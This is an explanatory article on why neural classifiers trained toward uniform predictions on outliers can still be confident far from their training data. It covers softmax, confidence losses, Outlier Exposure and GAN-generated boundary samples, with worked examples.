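# Why classifiers trained to be uncertain on outliers still give confident predictions far from their training data

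## Classifiers, confidence scores and outliers

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a scanned digit as one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the labelled data the network learned from. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. Neural networks often assign a high probability to one class even when the input is an outlier, which matters wherever somebody acts on the output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that keeps making confident diagnoses when it should flag the hard cases for a doctor.

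One remedy is to add outliers to the training data and train the network to give every class equal probability on them. This lowers confidence near the training outliers, but in the most common family of networks, confidence usually climbs again much further out. The explanation starts with how a network computes its probabilities.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A network with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

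$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a network that classifies small images as cat, chicken or dog. For one image, the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, and their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 13.1, gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the network classifies the image as chicken.

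The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as probable as cat. Doubling the three logits widens the gaps between them and raises the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.90. Multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999994, with the ranking of the classes unchanged. So a network gives a class a probability near 1 whenever that class's logit is far enough above the others, and it outputs equal probabilities only when all the logits are equal.

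The largest of the class probabilities is the network's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. It is 0.69 for the chicken image. It can never fall below $1/K$, which is one third with three classes and 0.1 with ten. Entropy measures how spread out the whole set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when the classes share it equally. For the chicken image it is 0.82, against a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Confidence determines entropy at the extremes but not in between. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence but different entropies. In practice this seems to make little difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring inputs by how far the output lies from the uniform distribution, a quantity closely related to entropy, and the results were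 close to those from confidence.

The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which for a labelled example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and about 2.3 if it shows a dog. The loss keeps shrinking even after the network ranks the correct class first, because raising the correct logit further above the others always brings $p_y$ closer to 1. Ordinary training therefore pushes towards wide gaps between logits on the labelled data, but it doesn't directly constrain the gaps anywhere else. The label can also be a spread of probabilities rather than a single class, and the loss is then the average of $-\log p_k$ weighted by that spread. This makes it possible to train a network towards equal probabilities on outliers.

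### Why every input gets a class

When the three-class network receives a photograph of a lorry, it still has to divide a probability of 1 among cat, chicken and dog, because it has no output for "none of these". *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem to the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, every input would belong to one of the three classes, so the network would not need a "none of these" output.

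A classifier assigns each point in input space to the class with the largest logit, so the class regions together cover the whole space. If the space is unbounded, a finite number of regions can cover it only if at least one of them is also unbounded. That region includes points arbitrarily far from any example of its class. For this reason, *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) describes the decision boundaries of ordinary classifiers as "unbounded/open" and contrasts them with the preferred kind, which would close tightly around the labelled data.

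None of this forces the network to be confident. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 also pick out a class, though a reader would know not to rely on it. But near-ties are uncommon. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, softmax is a smooth version of a function that gives all the probability to the largest score, and because the exponential grows fast, small additions to a logit can shift the probabilities a lot. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, adds that softmax makes the classes compete, so a high probability for one pushes the others down, which can inflate confidence on outliers. One alternative it tests replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease class, so that every output can be low at once.

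### Flagging outliers with a threshold

If a classifier tends to be less confident on outliers than on familiar inputs, we can use its confidence to tell them apart. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline does this by comparing a trained classifier's confidence on each input with a fixed threshold. It flags the input as an outlier if the confidence is below the threshold and otherwise accepts it as in-distribution. The method needs no extra training or second model.

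The choice of threshold trades one kind of mistake for another, so researchers usually report two numbers. Suppose a classifier has processed 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 outliers, with these confidences:

| Inputs | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 in-distribution | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, and 17 values between 0.90 and 0.99 |
| 5 outliers | 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.995 |

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five outliers, those at 0.70 and 0.995, so FPR95 is 40%.

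AUROC measures how well the scores separate in-distribution inputs from outliers without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random outlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Here, the 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 outliers form 100 pairs. All 20 in-distribution inputs score above the outliers at 0.35 and 0.40, 19 score above the one at 0.55, 18 score above the one at 0.70, and none score above the one at 0.995. The in-distribution input scores higher in 77 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 77%. The outlier with 0.995 confidence accounts for 20 of the other 23 pairs, and any threshold that rejects it also rejects every in-distribution input.

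Papers disagree about which group counts as "positive" when they compute FPR95. The definition above treats in-distribution inputs as positive. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does too, but it reports the complement, the share of outliers rejected. Its figure of 14.0% for an ordinary photo classifier tested on images of scenes corresponds to an FPR95 of 86.0%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and counts the in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. On the toy data above, that means catching all five outliers, which takes a threshold above 0.995 and flags all 20 familiar inputs. The classifier's FPR95 is then 100%, compared with 40% under the definition above. AUROC is the same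 under both conventions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the baseline by feeding random Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's average confidence was 91%, but the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. Such confidence scores are a poor guide to how likely a network is to be right. Threshold detection depends only on how the scores rank inputs, so it can still work when a network is very overconfident, as long as familiar inputs usually score higher than outliers.

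The baseline remains useful. *VOLTA* (2026) calls it the simplest and most widely used baseline, and *AOE* (2026), which studies training with a uniform target for outliers, still scores inputs by maximum softmax probability. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods and found none that performed best on every dataset. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the baseline reached an AUROC of 76% on the harder outliers and 85% on the easier ones.

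### Two meanings of "far from the training data"

The first meaning is ordinary geometric distance. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with no edges. It can be moved away from the data without limit, for instance by multiplying every number by 10, then 100, then 1,000. The network sets no upper limit on measurements such as income or temperature. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used two-class problems to test whether classifiers become less certain far from the data, as one might hope. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that falls back on its starting assumptions where it has no data, returned to probabilities of about 0.5 on outliers. Networks with the ReLU activation, a piecewise-linear unit used in a large share of neural networks, were no less certain on distant outliers than on ordinary test data.

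Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so no two such images can be more than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart. When people who work on images speak of "far" outliers, they usually mean images with unfamiliar content. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of object as near outliers, and digits, textures and scenes as far ones. They don't count a blurry photograph of a dog as an outlier, since "dog" is one of the known classes. For ImageNet, they sorted the outlier datasets by how hard they were to detect, which has even less to do with distance.

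Outliers that are far in this second sense are usually, but not always, easier to detect. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the confidence baseline scored an AUROC of 80% on near outliers and 78% on far ones. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) found that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the ordinary loss sometimes gave highly confident labels to photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like any of the ten classes. This happened in some training runs but not others, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

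Evidence about one kind of distance does not necessarily apply to the other. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the main result of *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for unbounded space, and they say it does not directly apply to images.

### The puzzle

In 2017 Lee and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pushes a classifier towards equal probabilities on outliers. They chose outliers close to the labelled data, on the intuition that the effect "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". A year later Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, under a mild condition, approach complete certainty as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. In 2019 Vernekar and colleagues connected these results. They trained a network with Lee's loss on outliers close to two clusters of points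 in a plane, and found that it still made highly confident predictions for many points further out. A network can therefore learn to be uncertain on the outliers used in training and still be confident about inputs that resemble the labelled data even less.

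## The loss that pushes outlier predictions towards uniform

Ordinary cross-entropy has no term for outliers, so Lee and colleagues added one. Their confidence loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled examples drawn from $P_{\text{in}}$. The second, the KL term, is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's output and $U$ on outliers drawn from a second distribution, $P_{\text{out}}$. The uniform distribution $U$ gives every class a probability of $1/K$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical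 and positive otherwise. Researchers call a network trained this way a confident classifier, although the added term is meant to make the network less confident.

The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a confident prediction on an outlier compared with a wrong prediction on a labelled example. At $\beta = 0$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and chose among them using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset they planned to test on, so their choice used some information about the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation outliers to fix the weight early, at 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose values that left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

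Training on outliers could lower classification accuracy, because the same weights are trained on both terms of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.2% on photographs of house numbers and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. More recent networks seem to lose a little accuracy. In the comparisons in *AOE*, training with uniform targets on real outliers lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

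### Cross-entropy against a uniform target

Writing out the divergence shows that the KL term is a familiar loss in disguise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k} = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k}_{\text{cross-entropy against } U} - \log K$$

The first part is the cross-entropy for an example whose label is spread equally over all the classes. The second part, $\log K$, doesn't depend on the network, so it doesn't affect training. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out and write their loss as a cross-entropy.

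Suppose the cat, chicken and dog classifier receives a photograph of a lorry and outputs probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The cross-entropy against the uniform target is 1.41. Subtracting $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ leaves a KL term of 0.31.

Giving each outlier a new random label every time it appears in training has the same effect. The network can't predict a random label, so it does best by giving every class the same probability. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017) uses random labels to train several networks together, and shows that the gradient of the KL term equals the average gradient of ordinary cross-entropy under random labels. Random labels also come close to uniform targets in practice. With one random class per outlier, *AOE* measured an FPR95 of 20.5% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, against 19.8% with uniform targets.

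To see how the KL term changes a network, we need its gradient with respect to the logits. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the cross-entropy part is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j$$

The derivative of the first piece with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. The derivative of the second is $1/K$. So

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

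Training moves each logit against its gradient. For the lorry, the gradients are $-0.13$ for cat, $0.36$ for chicken and $-0.23$ for dog, so chicken's logit falls and the other two rise. The logits stop changing only when every class has probability $1/K$.

### Maximising entropy directly

A seemingly equivalent approach is to reward the network for high entropy. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) does this on ordinary training data to reduce overfitting. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) does it on heavily altered inputs to question-answering models. Maximising entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence with its arguments swapped:

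$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel U) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

For the lorry this gives $1.10 - 0.82 = 0.28$, close to the 0.31 from the other direction. Both divergences reach their minimum of zero only at the uniform distribution, so Vernekar and colleagues describe Lee's KL term as maximising the entropy of the outputs. That correctly describes the intended result of training, but the two losses behave very differently before the outputs become uniform.

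The derivative of a softmax probability $p_j$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_j(1 - p_k)$ if $j = k$ and $-p_j p_k$ otherwise. Applying this to $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel U)}{\partial z_k} = p_k(\log p_k + 1) - p_k\sum_j p_j(\log p_j + 1) = p_k\big(\log p_k + H(p)\big)$$

A two-class network that gives an outlier probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 is making the kind of mistake that outlier training should correct. The KL term is about 2.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with a gradient of 0.499 on the first logit. The entropy version of the loss is 0.685 nats, with a gradient of only 0.007 on the same logit. The table compares the two at other levels of confidence.

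| Confidence | KL(U‖p): loss | KL(U‖p): gradient | KL(p‖U): loss | KL(p‖U): gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.499 | 0.685 | 0.007 |
| 0.999999 | 6.21 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.00001 |

The two losses are almost interchangeable near the uniform distribution. As confidence rises, the KL loss grows without limit and its gradient approaches one half. The entropy loss can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Its gradient peaks at a confidence of about 0.82 and then falls towards zero, so it barely corrects a very confident mistake.

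This is because the factor $p_k$ in front is close to zero for a class with almost no probability. For the class with nearly all the probability, $\log p_k$ and $H(p)$ are both close to zero, so the bracket is too. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models whose answers have become too similar, and uses $\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p)$ because the entropy gradient gives low-probability answers almost no weight. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) uses $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel U)$ to train a second network that generates outliers, but trains the classifier itself with $\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p)$ because that direction gives stronger gradients.

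How much this matters probably depends on whether the network is already trained when it first sees outliers. A network with small random weights gives every class roughly equal probability, so if outliers are present from the beginning, it may never start making confident mistakes on them. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned trained classifiers on outliers. Such a classifier can already be very confident on some of those outliers, and the entropy version would have trouble correcting those predictions.

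### Other penalties with the same minimum

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) proposed practically the same loss in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, calling it the entropic open-set loss. It is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled inputs and $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$ on outliers, which is the KL term without the constant. They note that this outlier term is similar but not identical to entropy, and they prove that equal probabilities minimise it.

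In one experiment, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and was tested on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The loss raised average entropy on the Devanagari characters from 0.32 with ordinary training to 1.98, close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30. On digits, entropy rose only from 0.015 to 0.050. With a threshold that accepted 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 96% of the digits, compared with 8% after ordinary training. The loss did not help a CIFAR-10 network trained with photographs of other objects as outliers. With a threshold that accepted 1% of house-number images, the share of CIFAR-10 images it accepted and correctly classified fell from 46% to 43%.

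Dhamija and colleagues also looked at how a network makes its logits equal. The last layer computes the logits from a list of intermediate numbers, called features. If that layer has no constant terms and all the features are zero, all the logits are zero and therefore equal. Large features can also produce equal logits if their contributions to the different logits happen to match, but a small change in the features can then make the logits unequal. To prevent this, they proposed a second loss, called Objectosphere, which also pushes the features of outliers towards zero and keeps those of labelled inputs large. Average entropy on the Devanagari characters rose only slightly, to 2.03.

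Hein and colleagues penalise only the leading class. Their outlier term is the logarithm of the confidence:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x) = \max_k \log p_k$$

It too is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. One advantage of this penalty is that it tracks the quantity a detector uses. The KL term does not always do so, because it penalises a very low probability for any class as well as a very high one. Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its confidence is 0.11, almost the lowest possible, yet its KL term is 1.06 nats, about the same as for a network that gives one class a probability of 0.78 and divides the rest equally.

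The gradient of Hein's penalty with respect to the leading logit is $1 - p_{\max}$. For the two-class mistake with $p_{\max} = 0.999$, it is 0.001, even smaller than the entropy gradient. The networks may not have been trained with this penalty, since *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) describes the earlier method as cross-entropy against a uniform distribution.

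Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found another problem with penalising only the largest probability. Pushing down the most probable class on an outlier tends to raise another class into its place, which then has to be pushed down too. They replaced this penalty with the sum of the absolute differences $|p_k - 1/K|$, which moves every class towards $1/K$ at once. The gradient of this sum is also nearly zero for the confident mistake, at 0.002. Even so, they got better detection than Hendrycks and colleagues' method when fine-tuning networks that had already finished ordinary training. Their loss also has a term that ties average confidence on labelled data to training accuracy, so the improvement can't be credited to the new outlier penalty alone. But the result suggests that the method can still work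 when the gradient is weak on the most confident mistakes.

### Whether uniform is the right target

All these losses treat every outlier as equally unlike every class. *AOE* argues that this throws away useful information. A school bus is an outlier for a network that knows only cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. The gradient $p_k - 1/K$ takes no account of this. In a small training step of size $\eta$ on the logits, the gap between any two of them changes from $z_i - z_j$ to

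$$(z_i - z_j) - \eta\,(p_i - p_j)$$

The larger of two logits always has the larger probability, so every gap between logits shrinks, including the one between truck and cat. *AOE* calls this the over-softening effect.

Its remedy is to replace the uniform target with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction. The method divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and applies softmax. At $T = 1$ the target is the prediction itself, and as $T$ grows the target approaches uniform. Training adjusts $T$ along with the network, and $T$ typically settles between 1.5 and 2 before falling further. This makes the correction much gentler. With $T = 2$ and the target held fixed, the gradient for the two-class mistake at 0.999 is about 0.03, compared with 0.499 for a uniform target.

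The new targets improved detection in most of the tests. FPR95 on near outliers fell from 19.8% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, and from 30.7% to 30.1% for CIFAR-100. The largest gain was on far outliers for CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%, although results there varied by two or three points between training runs. *AOE* acknowledges that the advantage may shrink when the training outliers have little in common with any class, because the flattened targets are then already close to uniform.

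The theoretical case for over-softening is weaker than these results. It rests on an upper bound for the difference between average confidence on in-distribution inputs and on outliers. The bound subtracts two terms. One depends on the average gap between an outlier's top two logits, and the other depends on both the average and the variance of this gap. *AOE* interprets the second term as a penalty for shrinking the gaps too far. But the proof assumes an average gap below $\log(K-1)$, and in that range a smaller average gap reduces both terms if the variance stays the same. Confidence on an outlier also cannot fall below $1/K$, which a uniform prediction already reaches. If flattened targets help, the benefit must come from better predictions on in-distribution inputs, or on outliers that were not in the training set.

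### The ideal solution

With unlimited data, and a network flexible enough to output any probabilities at any input, we can work out exactly what the confidence loss asks for. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x, y)$ be the density of labelled examples at input $x$ with class $y$, let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be its sum over the classes, and let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the density of training outliers. Leaving out constants, the contribution of a single input $x$ to the loss is

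$$-\sum_y \Big[p_{\text{in}}(x, y) + \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big] \log p(y \mid x)$$

This is a cross-entropy with the square brackets as weights. Under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, the minimum is at probabilities proportional to the weights:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x, y) + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

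This is the true probability of each class where there are only labelled examples, $1/K$ where there are only outliers, and a weighted average of the two where both occur. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the two densities are equal at an input whose label is certain. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal confidence is $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 raises it to 0.70, and setting it to 2 lowers it to 0.40. So if the training outliers overlap with the labelled data, even a perfectly trained network can be unsure about an ordinary input.

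Meinke and Hein derive the same mixture by assuming that some fraction of all inputs are outliers with uniformly random labels. $\beta$ is then the assumed ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs, so $\beta = 1$ assumes equal numbers of each. They add that the choice of $\beta$ should in principle reflect how much harm an overconfident prediction would do.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this solution to examine what the confidence of a perfectly trained network measures. If $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution under this mixture, the ideal confidence is

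$$r(x)\Big[\max_y p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The classifier's confidence therefore reflects doubt about both whether the input is in-distribution and which class it belongs to. With ten classes, an input that is 99% likely to be in-distribution but split evenly between two classes gets a confidence of 0.50. An input that is only 60% likely to be in-distribution, but would have a certain label if it were, gets 0.64. A confidence threshold would reject the first input before the second. This made little difference in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where classifiers trained in the same way, using several losses with different ideal solutions, detected outliers about equally well.

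### Inputs where both densities are zero

At an input where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are both zero, the formula for $p^*$ becomes zero divided by zero, and the input contributes nothing to the loss whatever the network outputs. If two networks agree everywhere else, they have the same loss even if one gives every class $1/K$ at that input and the other is completely certain.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend drawing training outliers from a distribution whose density is positive over the whole input space. This is possible in principle for images, because pixel values are bounded and uniform noise covers every possible image. But training uses a finite sample, which omits almost all of these images. In an unbounded space, any finite sample also contains no outliers beyond some distance.

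A positive density is not always enough either, because the ideal solution depends on the ratio between the two densities. Suppose the labelled data form two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, and the training outliers all lie inside a box around them. A Gaussian density is tiny far from its centre but never exactly zero. Outside the box $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is zero, so the formula reduces to $p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$, which is almost 1 for the nearer cluster except close to the boundary between them. The ideal solution is therefore itself confident far from the data. In practice no labelled example would appear that far out, so the training data would not push the network towards or away from this answer.

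Where there is no training data, a network's output depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the details of training. Sometimes the low confidence extends to kinds of images the network never trained on, such as scenes in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. When they trained a classifier on house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the share of scene photographs it rejected rose from 46% to 100%. When they swapped the two datasets, so that house numbers were the outliers, the share of house numbers rejected rose from 14% to almost 100%, but the share of scenes rejected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. They attributed the fall to the choice of outliers, because house numbers do not cover the range of images used in the test.

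## How outlier training samples are chosen or generated

A finite set of outliers can't cover an unbounded space, so anyone training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers has to choose where they will help most. Many researchers place them close to the training data, hoping that the classifier will also have low confidence farther away. The idea goes back to a small experiment in two dimensions.

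### Two squares around two clusters

Lee and colleagues drew two classes of points in a plane, each from its own Gaussian distribution, and trained a small network on them with the confidence loss. In the first run, the training outliers were 100 points scattered over the square $[-50, 50]^2$. The network was still confident near the clusters, in areas that held no labelled data. In the second run, the 100 outliers came from the smaller square $[-20, 20]^2$, and the network was confident only on the clusters. It gave the two classes roughly equal probabilities in the rest of the larger square, including the parts beyond the smaller square, where it had no training data.

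The first run went wrong near the data because the outliers were too sparse. The larger square has an area of 10,000, so 100 outliers amount to one per 100 square units, compared with one per 16 in the smaller square. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers from the larger square would have worked too. Matching the density of the second run would take 625, which is easy. But the larger square is 2.5 times as wide as the smaller one, so it needs $2.5^2 = 6.25$ times as many outliers for the same density, and with $d$ inputs this factor becomes $2.5^d$. With ten inputs, the factor is about 9,500. With the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, it has more than 1,200 digits.

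Lee and colleagues therefore proposed training on boundary samples, which lie just outside the region occupied by the labelled data, and assumed that low confidence would spread outward from there. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the plot ended at 50, only two and a half times as far along each axis as the training outliers. Those outliers also filled a whole square instead of following the edges of the clusters. Vernekar and colleagues later found confident predictions beyond their boundary outliers but inside a square of the same size.

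### Outliers from other image collections

In their 2017 image tests, Lee and colleagues used house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the labelled data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the training outliers, then swapped the two. The table shows the share of test outliers that each classifier rejected when the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images, first after ordinary training and then after training with the confidence loss. TinyImageNet contains shrunken photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

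| Test outliers | House-number classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the training outliers | 47.4% → 99.9% | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 49.0% → 100% | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| LSUN | 46.3% → 100% | 14.0% → 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% → 100% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

The house-number classifier learned to reject every kind of outlier in the test, but the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject only house numbers. The pattern was the same with a second network design, AlexNet, where the CIFAR-10 classifier's rejection of noise fell from 6.7% to 1.0%.

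In a separate test with house numbers as the labelled data, real photographs made better training outliers than synthetic noise. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence for choosing outliers close to the data. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because house numbers are also real photographs and they made poor outliers for CIFAR-10. Variety probably matters too. House numbers all look much alike, so a network can lower the KL term on them by responding to a few features that other photographs lack.

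For Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on a large auxiliary dataset of diverse images and text, which are available in enormous quantities. They aimed to detect kinds of outlier that the dataset does not contain. Their main image source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. The method's code repository, *Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), also offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 images.

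The cleaning removed images of the CIFAR classes, which would have overlapped with the labelled data. It also removed images from the classes of two scene datasets, LSUN and Places. If the network had trained on scenes, detecting them in a test would be weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar outliers. Images with "divisive metadata", the repository's term, were removed as well.

### Generating boundary samples

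Many problems have no large collection of suitable outliers. Lee and colleagues instead generated boundary samples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into artificial inputs. The discriminator $D$ receives real and artificial inputs and outputs the probability that each is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator is trained to raise this probability for its own outputs, which makes them resemble the real data.

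To get outliers instead, Lee and colleagues tied the GAN to the classifier through a shared KL term:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{classifier}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{classifier and generator}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]}_{\text{generator and discriminator}}$$

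$P_G$, the distribution of generated inputs, replaces $P_{\text{out}}$. The first two terms make up the confidence loss. The last two make up the ordinary GAN loss, but only the second of these depends on the generator. For a single generated input $x$, the generator's loss is therefore $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(U \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) + \log(1 - D(x))$.

The two parts pull in different directions. The GAN part is lower for inputs that resemble the data, and the KL part is lower where the classifier is uncertain. Here are some invented values for a two-class problem with $\beta = 1$:

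| Location of the generated input | $D(x)$ | Confidence | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a cluster | 0.5 | 0.999 | 2.07 |
| Edge of a cluster | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.34 |
| Far away, classifier uncertain | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Far away, classifier confident | 0 | 0.999 | 2.76 |

The loss is lowest at the edge of a cluster, which is where Lee and colleagues wanted the outliers.

Training repeats three updates. The discriminator takes a step towards separating a batch of real inputs from a batch of generated ones. The generator then takes a step to lower its loss. Finally, the classifier takes a step to lower the confidence loss, with labelled examples in the first term and generated inputs in the second. Lee and colleagues write that this procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily decreases the objective, but that argument seems to fail because the discriminator's step is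 meant to increase it.

With no outside outliers, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 25% of house numbers, 35% of TinyImageNet images and 39% of scenes. These shares are two to three times those after ordinary training, though still under half. On TinyImageNet and scenes, the classifier also did much better than one trained with house numbers as outliers. The house-number classifier rejected between 90% and 99% of each of the three photograph datasets.

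Lee and colleagues also tried adding a term that favours variety among the generated images. For CIFAR-10, this raised rejection to 45% on TinyImageNet and 49% on scenes, but lowered it to 13% on house numbers. They left the term optional because it complicated training and its gains were small and inconsistent.

In a two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points lay along the edges of two Gaussian clusters. However, the classifier had already trained on outliers from the square $[-10, 10]^2$, so the generator could learn where the boundary was from the classifier's output. Vernekar and colleagues objected that nobody would have such outliers if the GAN's purpose is to find them. When they repeated the experiment without pre-training the classifier, the generator produced points close to the clusters after much tuning, but the points covered only part of the boundary and were too alike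 to improve detection much.

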